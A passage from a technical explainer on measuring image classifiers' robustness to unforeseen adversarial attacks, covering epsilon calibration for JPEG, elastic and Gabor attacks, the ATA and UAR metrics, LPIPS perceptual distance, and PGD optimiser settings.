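|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2.5 (1 to 2) | 27.2 (16 to 32) |
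| JPEG, L-infinity form | 1.8 (0.0625 to 0.125) | 38.0 (0.5 to 1) |
| Elastic | 2.5 (2 to 4) | 34.5 (8 to 16) |
| Gabor | 0.0 (12.5 to 25) | 30.1 (800 to 1,600) |

For each attack, most of the drop in accuracy comes within a couple of doublings of epsilon near the top of the range, so an average over several epsilons depends on how many of them fall there. For the JPEG attack, average accuracy is 82.5% over the three smallest epsilons and 36.2% over the three largest. Kang, Sun and colleagues warn that including too many or too few epsilons from one part of the range can make an attack look artificially strong or weak.

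### What careless ranges do to results

Kang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in their May 2019 paper by deliberately distorting their own results. The full experiment tested networks trained against L-infinity, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic attacks on 32 combinations of attack and ε. To distort the results, they left out the small values of ε for L1, JPEG and elastic and the large values for L-infinity and L2.

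Leaving out L1's weak settings made it look like a stronger attack than L-infinity, L2 and JPEG, but this advantage disappeared in the full results. The cut-down results also made training against other attacks seem to give almost no protection against elastic, although the full results showed that it protected networks from weak elastic distortions. JPEG's weak settings were cut too, yet L1 still looked stronger than JPEG, so the same kind of cut can exaggerate one attack's strength more than another's.

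That bias took deliberate effort, but an evaluator could easily produce a similar one by accident. For example, the middle version's network trained against L2 at ε = 9,600, described earlier, resists elastic attacks only at small ε. Even if the attack were run correctly, an evaluator who tested only small values would report that L2 training also protects against warping, and one who tested only large values would report the opposite.

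In the 2019 version, Kang, Sun and colleagues took networks trained against L-infinity attacks and tested them with L2 attacks. Two restricted ranges of ε gave opposite impressions of how well the training carried over. The choice of range can therefore decide the conclusion even when both attacks only add numbers to pixels, without warping the image.

Some comparisons hold regardless of which L2 ε is treated as equal to which L-infinity ε. Kang and colleagues compared L2 training at ε from 300 to 4,800 with L-infinity training at ε from 1 to 16. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the other types. This pattern held at every ε where L-infinity training helped at all.

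### Measuring the altered pictures with a pixel norm

One way to compare the attacks is to ignore ε and measure the distance between each altered image and its original. The same distance measure can apply to every attack because each one outputs an image.

Pixel norms are the simplest choice. For the half-black picture, they give these sizes for the largest changes at ε = 1:

| Norm of the change | L-infinity attack | Elastic attack | Ratio |
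|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 255 | 255 |
| L2 | 64 | 2,040 | 32 |
| L1 | 4,096 | 16,320 | 4 |

The elastic change is 255, 32 or 4 times as large, depending on the norm, though a person probably wouldn't notice that the edge had moved.

*Walking on the Edge* (2019) measures its attacks with the L2 norm but concedes that no norm is suitable for judging whether people can see a change. It describes structural similarity (SSIM), an older image-processing measure, as limited too. The paper also warns that recent attacks change images so little that rounding pixels to whole numbers matters. Distance should therefore be measured on the rounded image that the classifier receives.

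### A learned distance and human judgement

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares how an image-classification network responds to two pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple form of it. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. The calculation scales every list to a length of 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all layers into one long list φ(x). The distance is

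$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

To check this against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures from ImageNet-100 and asked whether the two were the same. Each picture appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering L-infinity, L2, JPEG, the spatial attack by Xiao and colleagues, a recolouring attack and two new attacks, each at three strengths. As a control, some pairs were identical, and participants called 4.1% of these different.

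The share of "different" answers closely tracked LPIPS, with a correlation of 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier. Even LPIPS with an untrained network matched the answers better than L2 distance did. Pixel norms assigned very different distances to the five existing attacks, while LPIPS assigned similar distances to attacks that people found similarly visible.

So LPIPS can put JPEG and L-infinity attacks on a common scale of visibility, on average. The correlation is between averages for groups of images, so it is weaker evidence about any single image. The study also had no Gabor attack, and its spatial attack was the 2018 one, which doesn't smooth displacements with a Gaussian kernel. The study therefore doesn't show whether LPIPS matches human judgement equally well for stripes or smoothed warping. The distance also depends on the underlying network, so papers should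 name the network when they report an LPIPS value.

Equal visibility doesn't mean equal difficulty for a classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues used the human answers to choose settings with similar visibility, then trained a ResNet-50 against each attack. At the medium settings, the networks kept the following accuracy:

| Attack | Network trained against the same attack | Network trained against L2 |
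|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| L2 | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| JPEG | 74.8% | 56.6% |
| Spatial | 65.3% | 22.8% |
| Recolouring | 69.3% | 31.2% |

A network trained against JPEG resists it far better than a network trained against L2 resists L2, although people notice the two attacks about equally often. An evaluator could instead choose settings at which trained networks resist both attacks equally well, but people would then notice one attack more often than the other. The better choice depends on whether the evaluator cares about what people would notice or what a network can learn to resist.

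Human judgement is similarly ambiguous, because people notice a distortion well before it stops them recognising the object. A strongly warped picture of a dog is visibly different from the original but may still obviously show a dog. The raters in the 2023 study by Kaufmann and colleagues had to name the object, so their answers don't measure the same thing as the same-or-different test.

### Why a measured distance can't stand in for epsilon

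An ε defines which pictures an attack may produce, but a distance measured afterwards depends on which of those pictures the search chose, so one can rise while the other falls. Jordan and colleagues attacked a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to resist added noise combined with displacement. They varied the limits on both and measured LPIPS, multiplied by 1,000, and the loss of structural similarity (1 − SSIM), multiplied by 100.

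| Noise limit, in grey levels | Displacement limit, in pixels | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

An attack with limits of 8 and 0.4 can produce every picture that an attack with limits of 8 and 0 can. The attack with the larger limits still produced pictures closer to the originals by both measures, and it cut accuracy by a further 13 points. A small displacement presumably let it cause errors by changing edges, with less visible noise elsewhere. Replacing ε with the measured distance would rank this attack as the smaller one, although its limits allow more changes.

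The measured distance also depends on the network under attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues ran the L-infinity attack at ε = 32 against several networks and found more visible distortion when the network had been trained against larger attacks. The same attack at the same ε could therefore produce a larger average LPIPS against a network trained to resist attacks than against an ordinary one. This is presumably why Laidlaw and colleagues made the images for their study by attacking networks trained against the same attack.

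An evaluator can avoid this by having the attack minimize the common distance. Jordan and colleagues removed the usual limits and searched for images that fooled the network with as small an LPIPS distance as possible. The attack succeeded on every image. Allowing displacement as well as noise reduced the average distance by about a third. This compares the two methods at equal success rates, but it does not give an accuracy at a chosen ε.

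Laidlaw and colleagues instead limited the LPIPS distance directly, so ε is the largest perceptual distance permitted. On ImageNet-100, their strongest attack of this kind cut the accuracy of the most robust network they tested to 2.4%. This ε means the same thing for every change the attack can make, but the attack is new and doesn't convert an existing elastic or JPEG ε.

Training against an LPIPS limit gives some idea of how well this common distance covers the different attacks. Over the five existing attacks in the last table but one, the best such network averaged 46.4%, compared with 39.5% for the L2-trained network. The gain came from the spatial and recolouring attacks; against JPEG, L2 training was slightly better. Kaufmann and colleagues later tested both kinds of training on the eight core attacks of 2023, again on 100 ImageNet classes, and found a much smaller difference, 26.2%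 against 25.0%. The two tests used different L2-trained networks, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But several of the 2023 attacks, including Gabor noise, draw conspicuous patterns over the picture, and these may well lie outside a limit meant for barely visible changes.

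## Setting the optimiser: steps, step size and starting point

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same classifier at the same ε and get different accuracies. The value of ε defines which altered images the attack may produce, but the optimiser determines how well the attack searches them, and a weak search makes the classifier look more robust than it is. An accuracy at a given ε is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps, the step size and the starting point.

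### The 2019 settings

For JPEG and elastic, Kang and colleagues tie the step size to ε:

$$\text{step size}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\text{steps}}}$$

Under an L-infinity bound, PGD usually moves every variable by the full step size. For the JPEG attack at ε = 1, a 10-step search takes steps of 0.32 and needs about six of them to move a variable from one end of its range to the other. A 200-step search takes steps of 0.07 and needs about 28. The longer search can move each variable further in total and place it more precisely. Kang and colleagues made the step size proportional to 1/√steps because this is optimal for convex functions with kinks. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so this scaling isn't guaranteed to be optimal for these attacks.

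| Text | Attack | Steps in training | Steps in evaluation | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 paper | JPEG | 10 | 50 | ε/√steps |
| May 2019 paper | Elastic | 30 | 100 | ε/√steps |
| 2019 version | JPEG | 10 | 200 | ε/√steps |
| 2019 version | Elastic | 30 | 200 | ε/√steps |
| 2019 version | Gabor | 10 | 200 | ε/√steps, as written |
| Middle version | Gabor | 10 | 200 | √(0.001/steps) |

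Training uses fewer steps than evaluation because the attack has to run again on every batch. Kang, Sun and colleagues report that one evaluation on ImageNet-100 takes about 1 GPU-hour, while adversarial training takes 192 or more.

The 2019 version sets the step size to ε/√steps for every PGD attack, with no exception for Gabor. Taken literally, this rule would change each latent variable by 506 per training step at ε = 1,600. The middle version uses the same rule but replaces ε with a fixed length of √0.001, or about 0.032. This gives the training steps of 0.01 mentioned earlier and evaluation steps of about 0.0022. A step size that doesn't depend on ε fits the earlier reading of ε as a multiplier of the finished texture, since a stronger attack then needs no larger steps.

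Each entry in the released code's calibration files lists the attack, ε, number of steps and step size together, so readers can use these files to find which step size produced a given score. The example commands in the README by Kang, Sun and colleagues are less reliable because they don't follow the step-size rule. For example, one command for training against the elastic attack at ε = 8 uses 30 steps of size 1, but the rule gives a step size of 1.46.

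### Where the search starts

PGD starts from random values of the latent variables. Different starts can lead to different results because the gradient only describes the loss nearby, so the search may stop at a point that no small step improves. The slides for *WITCHcraft* (2020), a PGD variant that also draws a random step size for each coordinate, recommend randomness to avoid such points.

If the Gabor attack normalises its noise, it can't start from weights of zero. Normalising divides the texture by its estimated strength, and both would be zero, so the result would be undefined.

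The starting point matters less for the L1 form of the JPEG attack, which uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step t, it finds the best permitted point according to the current gradient, gives that point a weight of 1/t, and gives the previous result the remaining weight. In the pseudocode for the pixel version, the weight at the first step is 1, so the random start affects the result only through the first gradient.

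### The 2023 settings

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues chose step sizes by trying many values and keeping the most effective. They used one step size per attack for all three distortion levels. The table gives the ImageNet settings, and its last column shows the combined length of all the steps divided by the medium ε.

| Attack | Steps | Step size | Medium ε | Combined length of steps, in multiples of ε |
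|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 50 | 0.004 | 4/255 | 12.8 |
| JPEG | 80 | 0.0024 | 3/255 | 16.3 |
| Gabor | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 6.3 |
| Elastic | 100 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

The elastic attack's steps may be too short to reach its larger limits. If each step has an L2 length of 0.003, as is usual under an L2 bound, 100 steps can move the search at most 0.3. The high setting is ε = 0.5, so a search that started from the undistorted picture would never reach the limit, and raising ε from 0.3 to 0.5 would change nothing. A random start may already lie near the limit, but the search couldn't cross to the opposite side of the allowed region. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps of 0.006 would cover only 0.18, which is less than even the medium ε of 0.25.

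The search over step sizes is some evidence against this worry, because it would presumably have selected a longer step if the attack had been unable to move far enough. The code may also scale its steps in another way. But if the usual reading is right, the elastic scores at high distortion depend on the step count as well as on ε.

### Random and optimised damage

The table repeats Kaufmann and colleagues' scores for an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 75.2% of the 1,000 unaltered images correctly. The optimised scores in the second row come from a test of whether attacked images also fool other networks, and those in the third row come from the paper's main results.

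| Accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 | JPEG | Elastic | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes, 1,000 images | 74.3% | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| Optimised, transfer test, 1,000 images | 0% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Optimised, main results | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

Random changes account for about 1% of the total drop in the transfer test for JPEG, 23% for elastic and 61% for Gabor.

The number of variables helps explain this order. Suppose an attack has n variables that all affect the loss equally. If the attacker chooses the best sign for each change, the total effect is n times that of one change. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is about √n times that of one change, or 1/√n of the best total. This fraction is about 1/274 for a JPEG attack with 75,264 variables and, using the rough counts from the previous section, about 1/30 for elastic and about 1/22 for Gabor. This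 is only part of the explanation, because the real variables aren't equally important and classifiers are unusually sensitive to Gabor stripes.

The same arithmetic shows why guessing is a poor substitute for gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues compared PGD with a randomised grid search that tried 1,000 settings per image. On a network they don't name, UA2, the mean accuracy over the eight core attacks, was 74.1% under the grid search and 7.2% under PGD. The best of 1,000 random draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so it would achieve roughly 1% of the best possible gain for the JPEG attack above and about 14% for Gabor. The comparison confirms that using gradients is much more effective than random search, but it doesn't measure how close PGD comes to the worst case.

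### Why the two optimised scores disagree

For Gabor, the two optimised scores are 30.4% and 0.9%, although both are for an ordinary ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues don't explain the difference. Scores on other attacks differ too. The ResNet-50's UA2 is 13.2% in the transfer test and 1.6% in the main results, and JPEG is the only attack on which it scores zero in both.

Chance can't explain the difference. If the true accuracy under Gabor were 0.9%, about 9 of the 1,000 images would still be classified correctly, but 304 were. Different random starts can't explain it either, because the ResNet-50's UA2 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over five seeds.

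The transfer test could have used a smaller ε, but it probably didn't. A smaller ε should also have weakened the random changes, yet the mean accuracy without optimisation is similar in the transfer test (56.4%) and in a separate comparison in the same paper (55.2%). This evidence is imperfect because some of the eight attacks draw patterns that may not depend much on ε. The two tests could also have used differently trained copies of ResNet-50. However, a copy trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another, had only 2.7% accuracy against Gabor in the main results, so the training would have to differ in some more important way.

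The most likely cause is that the transfer test used a weaker search, with fewer steps, a different step size or a different loss. This would fit the zero for JPEG in both places. At medium distortion, the JPEG attack needs only about ten of its 80 steps to cross its whole range, so a much shorter search could still succeed. If the transfer search was weaker, the main results are the better estimates, because a search that finds more adversarial examples in the same set is closer to the worst case. The transfer test would then also understate how often optimised Gabor and elastic images fool other networks.

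### Checks on steps and seeds

Kang, Sun and colleagues repeated their grid of attacks and adversarially trained networks with 50 evaluation steps instead of 200, and repeated part of the grid with different random seeds. They found only minor differences in both cases. An evaluator who follows their settings is therefore unlikely to get a very different result by running the attack for somewhat more steps.

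Such agreement doesn't establish that either search found the worst case, because both may get stuck in the same way. Kang, Sun and colleagues cite Qian and Wegman's example of an L-infinity-trained network that appeared robust against L2 attacks but proved substantially less robust when PGD ran for a million steps. They warn that if this is common, networks may resist unfamiliar attacks even less than their own results suggest.

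A small spread across seeds has a similar limitation. Suppose two runs with different seeds each fool the classifier on 70 of 100 images, for 30% accuracy each time. If both runs succeed on the same 70 images, the combined accuracy is still 30%. If the second run's 70 include the 30 that the first missed, the combined accuracy is 0%. The spread of 0.1 points that Kaufmann and colleagues report is compatible with either case. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to count an image as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right in every run.

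In the 2019 version, Kang, Sun and colleagues say they are not confident that PGD comes close to the worst case for the elastic, fog, Gabor and snow attacks, although it usually produces a strong attack. They don't include JPEG among these attacks.

### PGD's failure on DINOv2

In the 2023 results, plain PGD failed badly on DINOv2. The network's accuracy under the L-infinity attack fell to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with attacks from AutoAttack. They first tried APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size during the run, and then added a targeted version that aims at particular wrong classes.

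| Network and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, PGD | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2, APGD | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2, APGD and targeted APGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, APGD and targeted APGD | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% |

Changing only the search removed nearly all of DINOv2's apparent robustness. The drop was smaller on the 100-class version of the test, where DINOv2 kept 39.7% at 4/255 under PGD and 17.3% under APGD, and only the targeted attack brought it to zero.

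In the first row, DINOv2 lost only 2.3 points when ε quadrupled from 2/255 to 8/255, while the ResNet-50 lost 22.9. Such a small loss is a warning sign that the search may be weak, because every picture permitted at 2/255 is also permitted at 8/255, and a competent search should do more damage as ε grows. Evaluators can look for this sign without running a second attack. The same check works for the JPEG and elastic attacks, whose permitted sets also grow with ε. It is less reliable for Gabor if ε is a multiplier, because raising ε then strengthens every pattern and makes the weaker ones unavailable.

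Kaufmann and colleagues don't say why PGD failed, but a common reason is a gradient that is zero or too small to compute accurately. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients* demonstrates the extreme case, in which PGD never moves the image and the model's measured accuracy stays at 100%. Lee and Chandrakasan, in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), found that such attacks can overestimate robustness because of numerical errors near zero and points where the network isn't differentiable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), found that seven of nine published defences relied on misleading gradients, and broke six completely and one partially.

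The scores for the other attacks also come from PGD, so DINOv2's accuracies of 14.3% against JPEG, 42.6% against elastic and 29.9% against Gabor may be too high. The JPEG score is the most suspect, because other large networks without adversarial training, such as ConvNeXt-V2-large and Swin-base, scored 0.0% against both L-infinity and JPEG. DINOv2 was the exception on both attacks, and its two scores were similar, so the same failure of PGD probably explains them.

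The elastic and Gabor scores are harder to judge. ConvNeXt-V2-huge scored 42.5% against elastic and Swin-base scored 32.0% against Gabor, so DINOv2 isn't unusual there. Either these attacks are harder to carry out against large networks, or PGD also searches poorly on the other models. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest comparing PGD with AutoAttack in future work. AutoAttack's adaptive step size should carry over to the latent variables, since these have ordinary L-infinity or L2 bounds, but they report no such test. Until someone runs one, DINOv2's place at the top of the benchmark, with a UA2 of 27.7%, is uncertain.

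### Faults in the released code

A correct ε and a sensible number of steps don't help if the code is faulty. Ecosyste.ms lists several reports about the 2019 code:

| Reported problem | Status |
|---|---|
| The Gabor attack breaks in PyTorch 1.8 | Closed |
| Undefined values when the gradient is zero in the JPEG and PGD attacks | Proposed fix, closed |
| Evaluation uses a weak attack, and results don't match the README | Closed |
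| Robustness of the trained models doesn't match the paper | Open |
| Step size for the snow and fog attacks | Open |

A maintainer can close a proposal without accepting it, so the released code may not contain a fix. The README specifies a PyTorch version that predates the Gabor problem, and a separate proposal to move to version 2.2.0 is still open. An evaluator with a newer PyTorch should therefore confirm that the Gabor attack runs and produces visible stripes before using its scores.

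Some forms of PGD divide the gradient by its length before taking a step. If the gradient is zero, this becomes zero divided by zero, and the undefined result spreads to the whole picture. Depending on how the code reads off the predicted class, it may then count the image as misclassified although the attack has found nothing, which could make the model look less robust than it is. Without the division, a zero gradient biases the result the other way, because the picture doesn't change and the evaluation counts the model as having resisted the attack. Evaluators can catch both problems by counting undefined values and recording the size of the gradient during the attack.

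The two reports of mismatched results concern the trained networks that produced the published accuracies, so they matter most to anyone using those accuracies as reference values. Because one report is still open, an evaluator should first run a released network at a listed ε, with the steps and step size from its calibration entry, and check that the accuracy matches the published value.

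## Choosing the epsilon range by adversarial training

No formula converts a JPEG, elastic or Gabor ε into an L-infinity ε, but an evaluator must still choose which values to test. In 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues matched the attacks by how hard they are to resist. They trained networks against each attack at many values of ε, then kept the six values at which those networks were about as accurate under attack as networks trained against L-infinity attacks are at L-infinity ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

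### The calibration procedure

The procedure measures difficulty by Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *advex-uar*, the code released with the 2019 version, define ATA(A, ε) as the best accuracy that any adversarially trained network reaches against attack A at strength ε. The calibration has five steps:

1. Find the smallest useful ε, which barely lowers the accuracy of a network trained against the attack.
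2. Double ε repeatedly until the trained networks' accuracy falls below a threshold or people can no longer recognise the pictures.
3. Train a separate network against the attack at each of these strengths.
4. Attack the trained networks at each strength and record the highest accuracy as the ATA.
5. Keep the six strengths whose ATA values lie closest to the six L-infinity values.

For CIFAR-10, the middle version gives the threshold as 40%. The threshold for ImageNet-100 is lower because it has more classes. Under some attacks, accuracy never falls that far. For example, networks trained against the fog attack still classify 64.7% of images correctly at its strongest listed setting, so something other than accuracy must have set the upper end of that range.

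The fourth step needs several trained networks because the best defence at one ε may come from training at another. Kang and colleagues found in 2019 that training at a larger ε than the test ε worked best. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, with PGD training, the network trained at the test strength nearly always has the highest accuracy. The older training recipe may explain the difference because it draws the attack's strength for each batch at random between 0 and ε, so a network trained at ε = 16 is trained on attacks with an average strength of 8. With this recipe, an evaluator who tested each network only at its own training strength could record an ATA that is too low.

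### Why calibration needs trained networks

According to OpenAI's 2019 post, an attack with a large budget uses it only against strong defences. This is why the same attack distorts pictures more when the network is better trained.

An undefended network outputs the attacker's target class after a small change to the image. The loss is then close to zero, and further steps have no consistent direction, so they probably mostly cancel out. An adversarially trained network takes more steps to fool, and the gradient keeps pushing the same values toward their limits. An evaluator who looked only at images made against an undefended network could therefore overestimate the largest ε at which images stay recognisable.

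An undefended network's accuracy is no better a guide. In the middle version, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracies at the six JPEG settings add up to only about 6 percentage points, so it scores at most about 6% at the weakest setting, where the best adversarially trained network scores 85.0%. The ResNet-50's accuracies would make all six settings look about equally destructive.

The elastic attack is the exception. It distorts the picture heavily even when the network has no defence, probably because such a network is harder to fool by moving pixels. The same ResNet-50's accuracies at the six elastic settings add up to about 100 points, so the attacker can often still gain from larger displacements.

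### The calibrated values

The table gives the ImageNet-100 values that Kang and colleagues list, with ATA in per cent. JPEG here means the L-infinity JPEG attack.

| L-infinity ε | ATA | JPEG ε | ATA | Elastic ε | ATA | Gabor ε | ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 0.0625 | 85.0 | 0.25 | 85.9 | 6.25 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 0.125 | 83.2 | 0.5 | 83.2 | 12.5 | 79.8 |
| 4 | 76.2 | 0.25 | 79.3 | 2 | 78.1 | 25 | 79.8 |
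| 8 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 72.8 | 4 | 75.6 | 400 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 40.1 | 1 | 34.8 | 8 | 57.0 | 800 | 44.7 |
| 32 | 12.9 | 2 | 1.1 | 16 | 22.5 | 1,600 | 14.6 |

The JPEG ε is one sixteenth of the L-infinity ε in every row only because both columns double from row to row. The ratio isn't a conversion factor, since the two attacks can give different accuracies in the same row. Accuracy is higher under JPEG than under L-infinity at a JPEG ε of 0.5 (72.8% vs. 66.9%), but lower at 2 (1.1% vs. 12.9%).

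The elastic ε is 1/4 of the L-infinity ε in the first two rows and 1/2 in the other four, because the calibrated values omit ε = 1. The Gabor ε is 6.25 times the L-infinity ε in the first three rows and 50 times in the last three, because the values omit 50, 100 and 200 between 25 and 400.

We can guess the missing Gabor accuracies from the selection rule. If trained networks had kept 75% accuracy at an ε of 50, the rule would have chosen 50 over 25, because 75% is closer to the L-infinity target of 76.2%. Assuming that ATA never rises with ε, it must lie between about 67.6% and 72.6% at all three skipped strengths. Trained networks would then lose at least 7 points as ε doubles from 25 to 50, but at most about 6 more as it grows eightfold to 400. Either resistance to Gabor noise falls this unevenly, or those three strengths were never tested in the calibration.

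Gabor's ATA is 79.8% at both epsilon 12.5 and epsilon 25. Doubling epsilon from 6.25 to 12.5 lowered ATA by 4.2 points, so it is odd that the next doubling didn't lower it at all, and the README doesn't explain why. Any average over the six settings therefore counts the same level of difficulty for trained networks twice.

### How close the match is

Adding up the gaps between each attack's six ATA values and those of L-infinity shows how well the calibration worked:

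| Attack | Sum of the six gaps, in points | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 13.5 | 4.6 at ε = 800 |
| JPEG | 27.6 | 11.8 at ε = 2 |
| Elastic | 39.5 | 16.9 at ε = 8 |

Doubling ε is too coarse a step at the strong end of the range. For elastic, ATA drops from 57.0% at ε = 8 to 22.5% at ε = 16, and neither is close to the L-infinity target of 40.1%. Interpolation suggests that an ε of about 11 would match the target, but doubling skips from 8 to 16. Other attacks, such as fog, fit even worse. Fog has a total gap of 86.8 points, most of it from the two strongest settings.

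Gabor has the best match of the three attacks, although Kang, Sun and colleagues doubted whether PGD comes close to finding the worst-case Gabor attack. The calibration matches accuracy under the attacks that PGD found, so the accuracies might no longer match if a better search found stronger attacks.

### The CIFAR-10 values

Kang and colleagues also list values for CIFAR-10, where they used a ResNet-56. They give none for Gabor.

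| L-infinity ε | ATA | JPEG ε | ATA | Elastic ε | ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0 | 0.03125 | 89.7 | 0.125 | 87.4 |
| 2 | 87.8 | 0.0625 | 87.0 | 0.25 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 0.125 | 83.1 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 0.25 | 78.6 | 1 | 58.2 |
| 16 | 46.5 | 0.5 | 69.7 | 2 | 45.4 |
| 32 | 23.1 | 1 | 35.4 | 8 | 27.8 |

The JPEG ratio is again constant, but it is now 1/32, so using the 1/16 from ImageNet-100 as a conversion factor would be wrong by a factor of two. The match for JPEG is also worse, with a total gap of 46.4 points. Half of that gap comes from ε = 0.5, where trained networks keep 69.7% against a target of 46.5%.

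The stopping rule may explain why the elastic column jumps from 2 to 8, a value that a user of the code reported as too large. At ε = 2, the best trained network has 45.4% accuracy, above the 40% threshold, so the doubling had to continue. If accuracy at ε = 4 was also above 40%, the next value was 8, where the accuracy of 27.8% is closer to the last target of 23.1% than any accuracy above 40% would be. On this account, the choice of 8 depended on the accuracy of trained networks, regardless of how far the attack could move an object.

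### From ATA to UAR

Once the six strengths ε₁ to ε₆ are fixed, a new model M gets one score per attack, its Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack. A score near 100 means that the model resists the attack about as well as networks that trained against it. It isn't a hard limit, since a new model can outperform the reference networks. The scores of an ordinary ResNet-50 in the middle version work out as follows:

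| Attack | UAR | Average ATA | Average accuracy of the ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 1.8 | 59.4% | 1.1% |
| Elastic | 24.9 | 67.1% | 16.7% |
| Gabor | 4.9 | 61.5% | 3.0% |

A UAR of 24.9 therefore means that the network is about a quarter as accurate on attacked images as adversarially trained networks are, not that it classifies 24.9% of those images correctly.

The JPEG score hardly distinguishes between networks without adversarial training. All eight listed in the middle version score 1.8 or 1.9, including a larger network trained on about a billion images. An average accuracy of 1.1% is close to the 1% expected from guessing, so even the weakest JPEG setting is too strong to separate these networks. The elastic attack does separate them, with scores from 22.6 for a ResNet-18 to 38.8 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix. A range calibrated on adversarially trained networks can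 therefore be a poor fit for other networks, although it is the range defence researchers need.

The middle version also averages the UAR scores for L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor into mUAR. This average leaves out L-infinity and L2, the usual training attacks. The ordinary ResNet-50 has an mUAR of 13.2, and the AugMix ResNet-50 has an mUAR of 23.2.

The choice of strengths affects these scores more than dividing by ATA does. For a single attack, every model has the same denominator, so ranking models by UAR gives exactly the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. The denominators affect only how much each attack counts in mUAR, and they don't differ much. Across the six attacks, average ATA ranges from 59.4% for JPEG to 74.9% for fog, so a point of accuracy against JPEG counts about 26% more than a point against fog. A different set of strengths could change a model's average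 accuracy far more than that.

The six strengths don't affect the score equally either. For JPEG, the four weakest contribute 90% of the denominator, so a model that matched the best trained networks at those four but classified nothing correctly at ε = 1 and ε = 2 would score 90.

### Ratios of sums and averages of ratios

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, use a similar score for CIFAR-10, the competitiveness ratio. They too divide a model's accuracy by that of networks trained against the attack, in their case the average of three ResNet-18 runs. But they divide at each strength separately and then average the ratios:

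$$\mathrm{CR}=100\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon_k)}{\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc* is the reference accuracy and n is the number of attack settings. Dai and colleagues argue that the difficulty of each attack type can still bias mUAR because mUAR weights the types equally. Their own average also weights the types equally, since it includes nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The two metrics differ in how they weight the strong settings within each type.

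Suppose a model keeps 3.3% accuracy against JPEG at ε = 2 on ImageNet-100, where the ATA is 1.1%. Those 3.3 points add 0.9 to its UAR. If the competitiveness ratio were averaged over the same six settings, the 300% ratio at this setting would add 50 to the average. The strongest settings have little effect on UAR, but they can greatly change an average of ratios because each ratio is divided by a small ATA.

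Dai and colleagues also stop matching the attacks by difficulty and space the strengths evenly, up to about 1 for elastic and 0.2 for JPEG. In the 2019 table, the best trained network has 58.2% accuracy against elastic at 1 and between 78.6% and 83.1% against JPEG at 0.2, so the elastic range ends at a considerably harder attack. Dividing by the reference accuracy partly compensates for this, but elastic is still one of the hardest attacks for existing defences. The best of 16 models scored 38.48 on it, whereas the best overall average was 67.76.

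Both scores use a range of attack strengths because a single strength can give a misleading result. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the relative robustness of two models could change with the perturbation budget, even under the same attack.

### What the calibrated scores revealed about L-infinity training

The clearest result from the calibrated ranges is that training a network against stronger L-infinity attacks can make it less robust, on average, to the six other attacks. Raising the training ε to 4 increases both the network's UAR against L-infinity and its mUAR. Beyond 4, its UAR against L-infinity keeps rising, but its mUAR falls from 42.3 at ε = 4 to 31.8 at ε = 32. An evaluator who tested only against L-infinity would miss this decline and conclude that stronger training was better.

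Kang, Sun and colleagues explain this as the network fitting L-infinity distortions at the expense of others. A simpler explanation would be that strong adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and with it the accuracy at weak settings, which make up most of UAR. But the middle version's results for training against L-infinity and L2 together suggest that this can't be the whole story:

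| Training ε, L-infinity and L2 | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR, L-infinity | mUAR |
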